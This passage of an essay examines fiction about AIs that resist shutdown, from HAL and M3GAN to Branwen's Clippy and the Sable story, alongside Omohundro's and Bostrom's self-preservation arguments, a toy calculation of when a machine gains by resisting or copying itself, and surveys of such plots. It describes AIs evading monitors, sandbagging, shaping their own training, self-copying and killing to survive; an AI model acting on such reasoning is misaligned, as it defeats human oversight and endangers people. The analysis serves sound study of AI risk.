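Naam gets the reader to care about this family before revealing that they are digital. A reader who then stops caring has to explain why the children's fear no longer matters. The children also make it hard to hope that the warship succeeds. From the human side, though, a ship carrying a thousand AIs away to found a colony is probably the escape that most needed stopping.

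But the surprise works only because the parent behaves so much like a human being. A lonely program could have run a second copy of itself for company, or slowed itself down so that the centuries seemed short. The parent considers neither, perhaps because either would have given the secret away. So the story makes a good case for sympathy with a machine that has human feelings, but leaves open what people would owe to a machine less like a human.

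The reader also hears only the parent's side. Even by its account, some AIs were arguing for an attack, so people had reason to fear one. The parent also behaves almost too well for the story to raise a hard moral question. It fires only at a missile, and it hopes that its children will one day offer humanity friendship. Naam never has to decide whether it would have been entitled to kill a warship's crew to save its children.

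### The doll comes back

In *M3GAN* (2022), Gemma, a roboticist at a toy company, builds a child-sized doll called M3GAN and gives the doll to her eight-year-old niece, Cady, whose parents have died in a car crash. M3GAN is supposed to protect Cady. She kills the neighbour's dog after it attacks Cady, and later kills the neighbour. She also tears the ear off a boy who is bullying Cady and chases him onto a road, where a car hits him.

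Gemma and two colleagues decide to get rid of the doll. M3GAN switches herself back on, nearly hangs one of the colleagues and causes an explosion in the laboratory. On her way out she kills Gemma's boss and his assistant. She has now killed four people, as many as HAL did. Neither man was trying to switch her off, so she can't defend these two killings by arguing that she has to stay on to look after Cady. Then she goes home to take Cady for herself. Cady uses another robot to tear her in half and stabs her processor with a screwdriver. As Cady and Gemma leave the house, a camera in Gemma's smart-home system turns on and follows them.

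In *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), M3GAN reveals that she survived through a backup in Gemma's smart home. The camera that moves at the end of the first film suggests that this copy was already running by then. As far as anyone knows, she has not hurt anybody in her two years in the house. She has also built an underground bunker and stocked it with supplies, despite having no body.

The friendly Terminator of the 1991 sequel was a different machine from the one that hunted Sarah Connor, so it had nothing to apologise for. M3GAN is the same program as before, or at least a copy with the same past, so the writers have to address the four deaths. They introduce a worse machine, a military android called AMELIA built from M3GAN's stolen design. M3GAN offers to help stop her in return for a new body. Gemma doesn't trust M3GAN and puts her in a small, harmless toy robot, which confines her and is repeatedly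 played for laughs. M3GAN tells Cady that she is sorry, and Cady urges her to help because it is right, regardless of her programming.

The film then shifts most of the blame to a human. AMELIA turns out to be a drone without a mind of her own. Christian, a campaigner against AI who has been working with Gemma, controls her and has been using her to frighten governments into getting rid of AI. Like RIFT, he is willing to kill people to protect them from machines, and his plan also backfires. AMELIA becomes self-aware after Cady and one of Gemma's colleagues try to win her over, and she kills Christian. At the end, Gemma asks Congress for laws that would let people cooperate with AI instead of only controlling it.

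None of this does anything for the people M3GAN killed. The only people who get to forgive her are the ones who survived.

She completes her redemption by tackling AMELIA while Gemma sets off an electromagnetic pulse in M3GAN's arm, which destroys both androids. Then Gemma and Cady find another backup on Gemma's computer. The 2022 film ended in almost the same way, with M3GAN alive somewhere in Gemma's house, but this time her survival is a happy ending rather than a threat. The backup also makes her sacrifice harder to judge because, like whatever was left of P-1, it may not remember what happened.

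Audiences liked M3GAN long before she reformed. A clip of her dancing spread online before the first film opened, and the film took about $182 million on a budget of $12 million. The sequel took only $39 million. Jason Blum, one of the producers, said afterwards that they had overestimated how attached people were to her, and had thought they could change anything about her, including making her good. But they had also switched from horror to action and released the sequel in the summer, against a big racing film, so her redemption may not have been what kept people away.

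CinemaScore, which asks American audiences to grade new films, recorded a B for *M3GAN*, a B+ for its sequel and a C+ for *Transcendence*. The grades are for whole films, not their machines, but Will Caster's harmlessness doesn't seem to have helped *Transcendence* much. Caster healed the sick and killed nobody, but he was rather dull, whereas M3GAN made audiences laugh even though she killed four people.

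## The stories that AI safety researchers write

Most of the machines described so far have feelings about being switched off. HAL is afraid, and MAISIE is furious with the people who have killed her. Some people who worry about real AI have written versions of the plot in which the machine has no such feelings and everyone still dies. These include Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) and the tale of an AI called Sable in the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both depend on an argument that began with the example of a chess-playing robot.

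### Why would it punch back?

Yudkowsky criticised Hollywood's fictional AIs long before he helped to invent one himself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length plan for a benevolent AI, Yudkowsky (2001) imagined someone punching an AI in the nose. A human hits back by instinct, because evolution favoured ancestors whom others were afraid to hit, but an AI has no such ancestors. A very young AI might conclude only that it shouldn't stand in the same place next time. A slightly older one might ask whether the punch was necessary, and whether it should punch itself every so often.

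To hit back on purpose, the AI would have to work out that the attacker meant to hurt it and that people avoid hitting those who retaliate. It would also have to think the blow worth the trouble, which Yudkowsky doubted, since the onlookers would immediately want to destroy an AI that had punched a human. He called the theme of the resentful, rebellious machine "outright silly". Even an AI that set out to exterminate humanity, he wrote, would not make speeches about how people had had their time. (He did think one film cliché fairly realistic, that a newborn AI could take over the world's computer network in five minutes.)

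This gets rid of the grudge, but an AI could still have a perfectly cold reason to attack the engineer.

### The chess robot and its plug

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes a robot that sounds harmless because it is built to play chess. If the robot can foresee that it won't play chess once it is switched off, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and also to copy itself onto other machines and grab resources. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro compares the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He calls such tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

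Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later version from Omohundro's own website, addresses the roboticist's usual reassurance that "We can always unplug it!" The robot would try to prevent that. If it believes that the roboticist will keep trying, it gains a further subgoal, quoted in Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014) as "permanently stopping the roboticist". This resembles the engineer's death scene, but without the anger. The robot cares only about what the roboticist will do next, so it would have no reason to stop him if he were no longer going to try to unplug it.

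Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with describing one way an agent could still come to want something like revenge. It might rewrite its own goals so that it values punishing anyone who harms it, even when doing so harms the agent itself, and then let everybody know. People would believe the threat and leave it alone. Colossus also relied on deterrence, though it never needed to start valuing punishment. The drawback is that the altered agent would still want to punish an attacker when doing so no longer served any of its other goals.

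In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) put the argument in more general terms. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation comes first on his list of these goals. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, whereas people can have good reasons to do something, such as filling in their tax returns, without having a drive to do it.

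An invented example makes the reasoning easier to check. Suppose a machine's only goal is to have a library's books catalogued by the end of the year. It expects to reach the goal with probability 0.9 if it keeps running. If the librarians switch it off, they might still finish the job themselves, with probability 0.2. Count success as 1 and failure as 0:

- value of running: 0.9
- value of being off: 0.2
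- cost of shutdown: 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7

The machine places no value on its own survival, but it has a reason to avoid shutdown by any means that lowers its score by less than 0.7. If hurting a librarian doesn't lower the score, nothing in the calculation rules it out.

With the same figures, the machine might also have a reason to copy itself. Suppose it starts a running copy on another computer, and the copy would finish the catalogue with probability 0.88. Switching off the original would then lower the chance of finishing by only 0.02, so the machine can let the librarians do it. Bostrom makes a similar point about software that can duplicate itself. The survival of its goals matters, but the survival of one particular body need not matter much. It would therefore make little difference to this machine whether the original or the copy gets away, though it may trouble a viewer who has grown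 fond of the original.

### When the figures change

It isn't difficult to invent cases where the machine has no reason to resist.

A machine may have no reason to resist shutdown once its job is done. If its goal is to deliver one cup of coffee, shutdown no longer threatens that goal once somebody is drinking the coffee. Bostrom warns in a footnote that even a job with an end may not be enough. He imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can keep recounting them in case it made a mistake. If another check would raise its confidence from 0.999 to 0.9999, staying on is still worth 0.0009. Almost any downside to resisting shutdown would outweigh that gain, but if there is none, the agent stays on.

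Resisting usually carries some risk of failure. Suppose that librarians who catch the machine resisting are so alarmed that they abandon the catalogue, reducing its chance of success from 0.2 to zero. If resistance works with probability *q*, resisting gives a 0.9*q* chance of success and giving in gives a 0.2 chance, so the machine should give in whenever *q* is below about 0.22. This is reassuring only while the machine is weak. A weak machine that expects to become stronger has a reason to behave well and wait, and Bostrom cautions against trusting good conduct that has no other basis.

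A machine's incentive to avoid being switched off also depends on what replaces it. If the machine has a 0.90 chance of achieving its goal and a newer system with the same goal has a 0.95 chance, switching to the newer system raises the chance of success by 0.05. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions a similar case, in which the less capable of two AIs with the same goals destroys itself to make way for the other. A replacement with different goals would threaten the old machine's goal.

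Finally, the designers could build acceptance of correction into the machine's goal. They might value a shutdown ordered by the librarians at exactly what the machine expected to achieve by continuing, here 0.9, so that it would lose nothing by being switched off. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, traces the idea of an agent indifferent to interruption to earlier work by Orseau and Armstrong, and by Soares and colleagues. But the designers have to get the value right, because at 0.8 the machine would still give up something to stay on, while at 1 it would gain from being shut down and might provoke the librarians into doing it.

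Chin also describes a more practical difficulty, which is that people want an agent that keeps going despite obstacles, but one that is very good at this may treat the person trying to switch it off as another obstacle. Asimov dealt with the problem in fiction by ranking obedience above survival, so he didn't have to work out how to build such a robot.

These cases suggest that "almost any goal" is too sweeping, although the reasoning holds for a large class of goals. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's thesis on imaginary agents with randomly chosen basic desires. He found that rationality alone biases such agents towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires they have. This is weak evidence about any particular machine, because companies don't choose its training at random.

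### Would it do that for a cup of coffee?

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls that some audience members stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him about this argument, though his nine-year-old nephew easily understood it. Other, calmer critics have raised stronger objections.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's makers have goals but the program does not. This is fair for an ordinary chess program, which evaluates moves on a board and cannot take being unplugged into account. Omohundro's robot, however, can predict what happens in the room. Once a system chooses actions by their predicted effects on the world, including on itself, whether its aim counts as a goal makes little difference to the people in the room.

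Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks people make a mistaken assumption about intelligence when they expect a machine to pursue its goal by accumulating the world's resources and making sure that nobody can stop it. She told Nautilus, a science magazine, that a person who goes to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't do these things. She likes an article by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who thinks it is large corporations that really pursue one goal whatever the consequences. Mitchell also thinks people expect this behavior from machines because the machines are fluent, since nobody imagines that Sora, a program that generates videos, worries about being switched off halfway through one.

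Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize, gave the same magazine the opposite view. He said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Even if nobody tells it to survive, he said, "it will derive this goal". He had recently told a London audience that a chatbot in a laboratory test really didn't want to be shut down.

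Mitchell's example is less damaging than it looks. The person fetching coffee does look before crossing the road, and would try to get out if somebody locked them in a cupboard on the way. But they won't hurt anyone over it, because they care about many other things and coffee matters little to them. In the library example, this amounts to a very high cost of resisting. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) also includes messy human motivation among the four difficulties he examines for the theory.

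But according to the orthogonality thesis, a machine needn't share those other cares, so pointing to people who have them doesn't refute the thesis. Mitchell has a stronger argument when she doubts that real systems will pursue one goal so relentlessly. Hinton assumes that they will pursue their goals consistently enough to try to survive. He also claims more than Bostrom, who wrote only that such agents would care about survival "to some degree", under a fairly wide range of conditions.

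### Clippy can't be sure

Branwen's story begins with a tired researcher at the company MoogleBook, who repeats an experiment because a reviewer has asked for error bars. The program, HQU, evolves by earning rewards on a huge variety of games and other tasks. It's just small enough to fall outside the reporting rules of an international agreement, so the researcher starts it and goes out drinking.

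At three in the morning, HQU realizes that it is an agent in a world and that its reward is software running on a computer. One of its tasks is to predict text, and it gets a snippet from an old website about an evil AI called Clippy that wants to make paperclips. (The name and the story's title come from the paperclip that used to offer help in Microsoft Office.) Clippy's situation is very like HQU's, so HQU considers whether it is Clippy and estimates the probability at 0.001%.

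HQU also imagines the end of Clippy's story, in which Clippy controls the computers, has its reward set as high as possible and can't be interrupted by anyone. If that ending is worth a million ordinary rewards, a one in 100,000 chance of it is worth ten. HQU starts to behave slightly more as Clippy would, notices this and takes it as further evidence that it is Clippy. Before long it breaks out, copies itself to a computer elsewhere and no longer has any doubt.

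Nobody has noticed that the original run ended with a score of zero, and the researcher is asleep, but Clippy doesn't know this. It has only one running copy, so any attack would be fatal. The safest plan is to hide for years if nobody is looking for it, but it has to act now if its makers have raised the alarm. Clippy is almost sure that nobody has noticed, since it still exists. With so much reward at stake, it decides to move fast anyway, which Branwen calls the biggest mistake it will ever make.

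P-1 kills Burke because of a forecast about him, whereas Clippy goes to war with everybody because it can't rule out that someone is trying to shut it down, although no one is.

Within days Clippy has stolen a fortune, rented computers and spread to about a billion devices. Branwen calls the copies "Clippæ" and says they are now practically immortal, because some infected machine always survives somewhere. They ruin the reputations of researchers who start to investigate, and turn people against each other online. A government AI called LevAIthan works out what is happening and orders its overseers to push the big red button. They don't have the authority to do so, so they run the analysis again, and drones wreck the laboratory while they wait. When people finally shut down much of the internet, they do more damage to themselves than to Clippy. A far more intelligent version of Clippy then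 wipes out humanity with microscopic machines. In the last scene the remaining missiles launch, apparently because Clippy can't be completely certain that nobody lives elsewhere in the universe.

Clippy behaves like the agent with 32 paperclips that checks one more time. Clippy acts without hatred, and each of its precautions makes sense if the reward is big enough and people's lives have no value.

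Clippy gets no sympathy either. Near the end, Branwen assures the reader that Clippy has no consciousness and cannot want anything, and that it only "fake-thinks" and takes "fake-actions". The passage ends, "(The deaths, however, are real.)" It parodies people who think a machine without a proper mind can't be dangerous, and it is a good answer to the Utrecht objection.

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* began as a response to a discussion thread on LessWrong, according to its posting there. Branwen offers the story as a way to imagine a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from unremarkable to unstoppable very quickly, using only effects that researchers had already seen by 2022. The references in its annotated bibliography may support single steps, such as a program suddenly getting better at a task, but they can't show that one step would lead to the next. The plot also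 needs a good deal of luck, which Branwen admits in the case of HQU's breakthrough. HQU doesn't reach self-preservation purely by Omohundro's route, since it reads about Clippy first.

### Sable doesn't wait for an attack

Yudkowsky co-founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells their story chapter by chapter. In the story, a company called Galvanic has trained Sable, an AI that has a long-term memory and reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 chips to see whether it can solve some famous mathematical problems. By the book's estimate, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think as many words as Sable has numerical thoughts that night.

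Sable's training has made it like knowledge and the efficient use of resources. During the night its way of thinking changes so much that Galvanic's alarms no longer detect thoughts of escape, and Sable realises that it could do more if nobody constrained it. It influences its next round of training so that later copies will share its plan. It chooses not to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, because a proof would attract attention. The engineers are delighted with the theorems it does prove, and sell Sable to other companies.

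The copies recognise one another and cooperate. They steal the file that contains Sable and start a copy that nobody is monitoring. Sable would like to make itself more intelligent, but more training might change what it wants, and it doesn't yet understand itself well enough to make the changes directly. The story is using Bostrom's point that goals matter more than bodies. Sable settles for slipping its own design into Galvanic's next product, Sable-mini, which soon reaches the general public. It befriends lonely people, earns money as a remote worker and pays people to do physical tasks.

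After some months, Sable's main worry is that somebody will build an equally capable AI. It sabotages rival companies but can't reach some military laboratories, so it uses a narrower AI, which it has crippled to make it obedient, to design a disease that causes cancer. Sable-mini is the only hope of individual cures, and humanity devotes every suitable chip to running it. People make the same mistake in *Terminator 3* when they connect Skynet to everything to fight a virus that is Skynet itself.

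A tenth of the world's population dies in six months, and robots take over the jobs of the dead. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings, redesigns itself repeatedly and becomes vastly more intelligent than people. It builds so many fusion reactors that cooling them boils the oceans. Yudkowsky and Soares think Sable would probably kill the remaining humans deliberately, and that if it didn't, the heat or the loss of sunlight would kill them.

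In SuperSummary's account, nobody tries to switch Sable off, because nobody realises there is anything to switch off. The story therefore has neither the usual shutdown attempt nor any retaliation for one. Sable attacks people to stop them from building a competitor, but spares enough of them to keep the power stations running until robots can do it.

### Persuasion or science fiction?

In *Resources for Part II*, the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the scenario "isn't a prediction", and that a string of plausible choices soon makes any particular story unlikely. (Ten choices that are each 80% likely to be correct have only about an 11% chance of all being correct.) They often give Sable several ways to take a step, so that blocking one wouldn't save anybody. They present only the ending as a prediction, and compare it to a game against Stockfish, a chess program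 far stronger than any human. Anybody can predict that Stockfish will win, even though nobody can predict its moves.

The comparison holds if AI is both much more capable than people and working against them. Stockfish plays to win because its programmers designed it to. The chess robot and the cup of coffee were about whether a real AI would be an opponent at all, and Sable's story assumes that it would be.

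AI in Context, which makes videos about AI, retold the book's story in a forty-minute video and listed the changes in its notes. In the book, Sable's overnight run is a distributed program, like 200,000 brains sharing their memories. The video instead has many separate running copies that reason in words, like a scaled-up version of current language models. The video's makers say this change is not a criticism of the book's realism. They think more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to create a dangerous situation. They were already sympathetic to the book, however. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the page that accompanies the video, invites visitors to train for work in the field, but it also links to several of the book's critics.

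In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain that the book's title leads readers to expect plenty of evidence, but that the book instead offers vague theory, parables and a whole part about a fictional AI. The review on the blog Astral Codex Ten also calls the middle part "a specific sci-fi story", but describes its caveats as appropriate. Kraus (2025) states his reservation about the wider argument in the title of his Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

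Barnett and his colleagues are right that the Sable story isn't evidence. A story can show that a series of events is coherent and help a reader see what "unstoppable" might involve, but it can't show how likely any of it is. Yudkowsky and Soares defend writing one by saying that stories "can be compelling in ways that dry reason cannot". A critic who thinks the dry reasoning is weak would object that a story could persuade readers anyway.

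## What the stories share and where they differ

Clippy and Sable go to war with humanity although nobody is trying to switch them off. This is unusual in stories about attempted shutdowns, but they are not the only exceptions. The table lists the main machines described so far, in order of their stories' release.

| Machine | Threat | How it tries to survive | What it does to its attackers | Stated motive | Whose side the story takes | Ending |
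|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL 9000, *2001* (1968 film) | Two astronauts discuss disconnecting him | Kills people who could reach him | Kills one astronaut and three sleepers, locks the other out | The mission | The astronauts', with pity for HAL | Bowman disconnects him |
| Colossus, *The Forbin Project* (1970) | Governments cut its link, then sabotage its missiles | Fortified site, nuclear threats | Executes programmers, sets off missiles that kill thousands | Preventing war | Forbin's | Colossus rules |
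| P-1 (1977) | Its author tries to delete it; soldiers attack later | Spreads to thousands of mainframes | Kills an investigator, then blows up a building full of soldiers | Something like hunger and fear | Mostly P-1's | Seems to die, then prints a message |
| Skynet, *Terminator 2* (1991) | Operators try to switch it off | Starts a nuclear war | Kills most of humanity | Killing its enemies, by a Terminator's account | Humans' | Heroes destroy the research behind it |
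| The AI in "Kill Switch" (1998) | Its author is about to run a virus | Lives on the internet, with a home node | Arranges a shoot-out, burns targets from orbit | Protecting itself and showing off, by Esther's account | Humans' | A satellite destroys its trailer; another appears |
| Skynet, *Terminator 3* (2003) | Nobody knowingly threatens it | Runs on millions of computers | Starts a nuclear war | It sees people as a threat | Humans' | The missiles launch |
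| Will Caster, *Transcendence* (2014) | Militants and the FBI | Moves onto the internet | Pins them down, kills nobody | Healing people and the planet | His, by the end | Accepts a virus; some of his machines survive |
| MAISIE, "Flash Crash" (2019) | A nuclear war that isn't about her | Rents more computers | Nothing; she sends people to shelters | Her portfolio, then love | Hers | She dies |
| The parent, "Exile from Extinction" | Humans are hunting AIs | Flees in a spacecraft | Fires at one missile | Saving its children | The parent's | Escapes |
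| Clippy (2022) | None, but it can't be sure | Copies itself to about a billion devices | Ruins researchers, then kills everyone | Unlimited reward | Humans' | Clippy wins |
| M3GAN (2022 and 2025) | Her makers decide to get rid of her | Leaves a copy in a smart home | Nearly hangs one, kills two bystanders | Protecting Cady | Humans', then hers | Survives as a backup |
| The Entity (2023 and 2025) | Hunt wants the code that could destroy it | Spreads everywhere, then wants a vault | Sends agents to kill, prepares a nuclear war | Its own survival | Humans' | Grace traps it in a drive |
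| Sable (2025) | Possible rival AIs | Runs a stolen copy that nobody watches | Kills a tenth of humanity, later the rest | Knowledge and efficiency | Humans' | Sable wins |

In four of the thirteen rows (*Terminator 3*, MAISIE, Clippy and Sable), nobody tries to shut the machine down. All four stories date from this century. The first *Terminator* film also had no shutdown attempt, but its sequel added one. Later writers may have felt that audiences knew the plot well enough not to need a shutdown attempt, and in Clippy's story the machine itself has read about the plot.

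Much of the violence kills people who had not attacked the machine, so "retaliation" is too generous a word for it. HAL kills three people who are asleep, and Colossus kills thousands who had no part in sabotaging its missiles. When a few panicking operators try to shut Skynet down, it launches missiles at Russia so that the Russian counterattack will kill them. Of the machines that fight back, only Will and the parent in "Exile from Extinction" confine themselves to stopping their attackers.

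A story's sympathies seem to depend less on the number of victims than on whether the machine gets to talk. HAL, P-1, MAISIE and the parent all plead or explain themselves, and their stories are at least partly sympathetic to them. In the 1991 film, other characters explain what Skynet wanted, and the same is true of the AI in "Kill Switch". Colossus is an exception, because it talks a great deal but its story still favors Forbin.

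### Finding the last copy

HAL is the only machine in the table that somebody switches off by going into the room that houses it. Colossus is also in one place, but nobody can get in.

In RTÉ's *Why do so many films show AI going rogue and taking over*, Paula Murphy, who has written a book about AI in the movies, includes HAL among the screen AIs that have an "unfinal death", meaning that people seem to kill them and they later come back. She also mentions the boy in *D.A.R.Y.L.* (1985), who wakes from what looks like death, and an android in *Atlas* (2024) whom the heroine kills twice. HAL and the boy return without having hidden a copy anywhere. A studio that wants a sequel will find some way to revive the machine, and a backup is one of the easier explanations.

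In "Kill Switch", *Transcendence* and *The Final Reckoning*, the heroes defeat, or seem to defeat, a machine that has spread, but only because of something the machine itself does. The AI in "Kill Switch" keeps its main hardware in one trailer, Will lets the virus in, and the Entity moves into the drive. In the other stories the machine wins, as Clippy does, or hides until a last scene or a sequel, as P-1 and M3GAN do.

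Few of these stories make much of bargaining between the two sides. P-1 agrees to let the soldiers in, and the truce ends when they kill Gregory. M3GAN offers her help in exchange for a body. A bargain with a program that can copy itself would be hard to enforce, because people couldn't check that it had deleted every copy, and the program couldn't be sure that people had stopped looking for copies. Colossus, whose location everybody knows, imposes the most stable settlement in the table.

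### Why fight if a copy is safe?

Copying also weakens the usual reason for violence. If a copy is safe somewhere else, the machine can let the engineers pull the plug.

The invented library machine from the discussion of Omohundro and Bostrom is useful again here. It has a 0.9 chance of finishing the catalogue if it keeps running. A running copy elsewhere has a 0.88 chance, and the librarians on their own have a 0.2 chance. Let *p* be the probability that whoever switches off the original also finds and deletes the copy. Switching off the original then costs the machine

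0.9 − [0.88(1 − *p*) + 0.2*p*] = 0.02 + 0.68*p*

If nobody can find the copy, giving in lowers the machine's chance of success by 0.02. If the librarians are certain to find it, giving in lowers that chance by 0.7, the same as if there were no copy. When *p*, the probability that they find it, is 0.1, the machine can give in and still have a 0.812 chance of success, so a fight is worth starting only if it offers better odds. Attacking a librarian probably wouldn't improve the machine's odds, because everyone would start searching for copies.

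Several writers avoid this problem by putting every copy in danger. Gelman's virus is supposed to find and immobilise the AI, Max's virus can delete Will everywhere, and the code in the submarine leads to a weapon against the Entity. In "Exile from Extinction", frightened people want to eliminate AIs altogether, so hiding on another computer might not help for long. These machines have about as much reason to fight as HAL did, though Will hardly fights back.

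Deterrence is a poorer defence for a program in hiding. It works for Colossus because everyone knows what Colossus can do, but a hidden program would have to reveal itself to deter anyone, and would then lose much of the benefit of hiding.

Revenge and attachment are more convincing motives, since having a copy doesn't remove either. A backup couldn't bring Gregory back to P-1, which blows up the building only after the soldiers have killed him. A copy in the smart home lets M3GAN survive, but it doesn't give her custody of Cady. Her attachment to Cady doesn't explain why she kills two men on her way out of the laboratory, though. Sable also has a motive after copying itself. It has successfully hidden from people, but they could still build a rival that wants the same resources.

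The original might also not care about its copy. A person facing execution wouldn't take much comfort from having a twin, and a frightened machine could feel the same. That would be a good reason to fight, but none of the machines in the table gives it.

*Terminator 3* doesn't address the problem. Skynet is on millions of computers and the people at the base think they are helping it, yet it starts a war. Clippy isn't satisfied even with a billion devices, but it is being consistent, because the reward is so large that even a tiny *p* is worth killing everyone for.

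### Two machines that hold back

Samantha, the operating system in Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), is probably safer than any machine in the table, and she attacks nobody. Theodore Twombly, a lonely man, buys her and falls in love with her. When she briefly goes offline, he is the one who panics. She explains that she and other operating systems have been upgrading themselves so they no longer need matter to run on. She also admits that she is talking to thousands of other people and is in love with hundreds of them, which dismays him. At the end, all the operating systems leave together for a place she says he wouldn't understand.

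If Samantha, the AI in *Her*, doesn't need hardware, nobody can unplug her, and she has no reason to fight. But nobody in the film tries to unplug her, so we learn little about how she would treat someone who did.

The television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) is a better test, because a rival AI, Samaritan, wants to destroy the show's main AI, the Machine. Harold Finch built the Machine for the American government to predict terrorist attacks. It also foresees ordinary murders, which the government considers irrelevant, and Finch and a small team try to prevent them.

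By the final episode, a virus that Finch's side is using against Samaritan is also killing the Machine. Both AIs have kept copies. Samaritan's is in a Federal Reserve vault, which Finch and his colleague John Reese enter by claiming their briefcase holds a nuclear weapon. They infect the copy, but Samaritan sends a compressed version of itself to a Russian satellite through a rooftop antenna. Reese sends the Machine's copy up after it and dies when Samaritan's missile hits the building. The Machine's copy destroys the last of Samaritan and later returns to Earth. Most of these stories have no hunt for the last copy, and in this one people need a second AI to complete it.

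The Machine keeps a copy of itself to survive, yet it helps its friends spread the virus that is killing the original. It uses force to protect people, sending snipers to save Reese from Samaritan's agents and later guiding him as he fights them, but it seems to have no interest in getting even. It stops Sameen Shaw, a member of the team, from taking revenge on the man who murdered her friend Root, though Shaw kills him a week later.

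An AI's goals may matter more than whether it has a backup. Samaritan also has copies, but having them doesn't make it gentler. By the end all of them are in danger, which gives it a reason to fight, but the Machine is in much the same position and behaves differently.

The original Machine still dies. It talks to Finch about death in Root's voice, and its copy later receives the messages it left. This lets the writers show the character's death and also have a version of it survive. Kubrick dropped the second HAL from his script, so his film has only the death.

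### How common is the plot?

A table that lists only stories with this plot can't show how many other AI stories lack it. Chris Noessel of the site Sci-fi Interfaces counted a wider range of themes in *Untold AI* (2018), a study of AI in film and television. He began with a list from a workshop in Norway and added titles from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. He asked what each of 120 works implied people should do about AI and sorted the answers into 35 lessons, of which one work could have several.

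The most common lesson in *Untold AI* was that AI will make useful servants. The idea that AI will seek liberation ranked 6th, that it will seek to eliminate humans 14th, and that it will violently defend itself against real or imagined threats 16th. The idea that AI can be copied, so that small problems become large ones, ranked 27th. Violent self-defence is therefore a familiar theme but far from the main one. The ranking doesn't show how often it appears in the same story as copying. Noessel calls the tagging "much more of a craft than a science". He also left out books, so P-1's story isn't counted. American companies helped make 103 of the 120 works.

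Noessel then compared these lessons with the concerns in published manifestos about AI, and found none that matched the lesson about copying. He grants that an escaped AI would be hard to kill partly because it could copy itself, but thinks this is a secondary concern, since copying isn't a problem if the AI is beneficial. That is true, but an escaped AI that people want to kill is presumably not beneficial.

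The plot does better in Noessel's ranking of works that stick to the science, which appears alongside *Untold AI video*. *Person of Interest* came first, *Colossus* third, *2001* fourth and *The Terminator* eighth. However, Noessel multiplied each work's score by its Rotten Tomatoes rating, so the ranking also reflects how well the works were reviewed.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) covers 824 works, including 95 scientific books. The three researchers, from Google DeepMind and Princeton, asked a language model to recall the moments when a robot or AI made a decision, describe what it did and invent alternatives. They didn't process the text of the books or scripts.

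They also had a model label the reasons for the machines' bad decisions. Self-preservation ranked sixth at 5.1%, well behind misinterpreting instructions at 14.8%. The labels cover 13,058 moments from 783 works, or nearly 17 per work, so 5.1% is not the share of stories in which machines fight for survival. Assuming one reason per moment, self-preservation would make up about 6% of the reasons if it appeared exactly once in every work. The 5.1% could therefore reflect a theme that appears once in most stories, or one that appears often in a few stories and never in the rest.

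The labels are also unreliable because the model sometimes gets plots wrong. In its version of *The Terminator*, Skynet launches the missiles to preserve life on the planet. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the threat Skynet saw to itself, but argue that they don't need exact plots to build a test of AI ethics. That is reasonable, but such errors are a serious weakness when the labels are used to count motives. The model's account of HAL also omits the conversation in which the astronauts discuss disconnecting him, and has him kill Poole to protect the mission's secret.

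People who know the films can also disagree about motives. A University of Edinburgh list of AIs in film gives conflicting instructions as the cause of HAL's violence but describes the robot in *Ex Machina* as willing to do anything to survive. A count that allows only one reason per machine could easily leave out HAL's fear of disconnection.

Sermanet and colleagues report that only 21.2% of the fictional machines' decisions agreed with human judgement. The figure is based on three people's judgements of at most 51 decisions from six works: *2001*, *The Terminator*, *R.U.R.*, Asimov's "Runaround", *WALL-E* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is philosophy rather than fiction. A low score is not surprising in such a small sample that includes HAL, Skynet and Čapek's robots.

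The model also turned the stories into rules for robots. One rule based on *R.U.R.* forbade a robot to start violence against people "unless in immediate self-defense". When the researchers had the model check the rule for problems, it found that a robot could use the exception to justify harming people. It eventually rewrote the rule to ban any self-defence that might hurt a human, as Asimov's laws of robotics had done in 1942.

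For Skynet, the model offered eight possible decisions. All three judges rejected launching the missiles and approved of six alternatives, such as explaining its concerns to humanity. The judges disagreed about the remaining option, which was for Skynet to cut itself off from the network and in effect shut itself down, in case it was dangerous.

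## What the public fears and when it pities the machine

Counting motives in stories doesn't show what audiences take away from them. Critics have several theories about why a machine that refuses to be switched off frightens people. Pollsters have asked the public about real AI, and psychologists have left people alone with a robot that begged to stay on, to see whether they would switch it off.

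### What the machine might stand for

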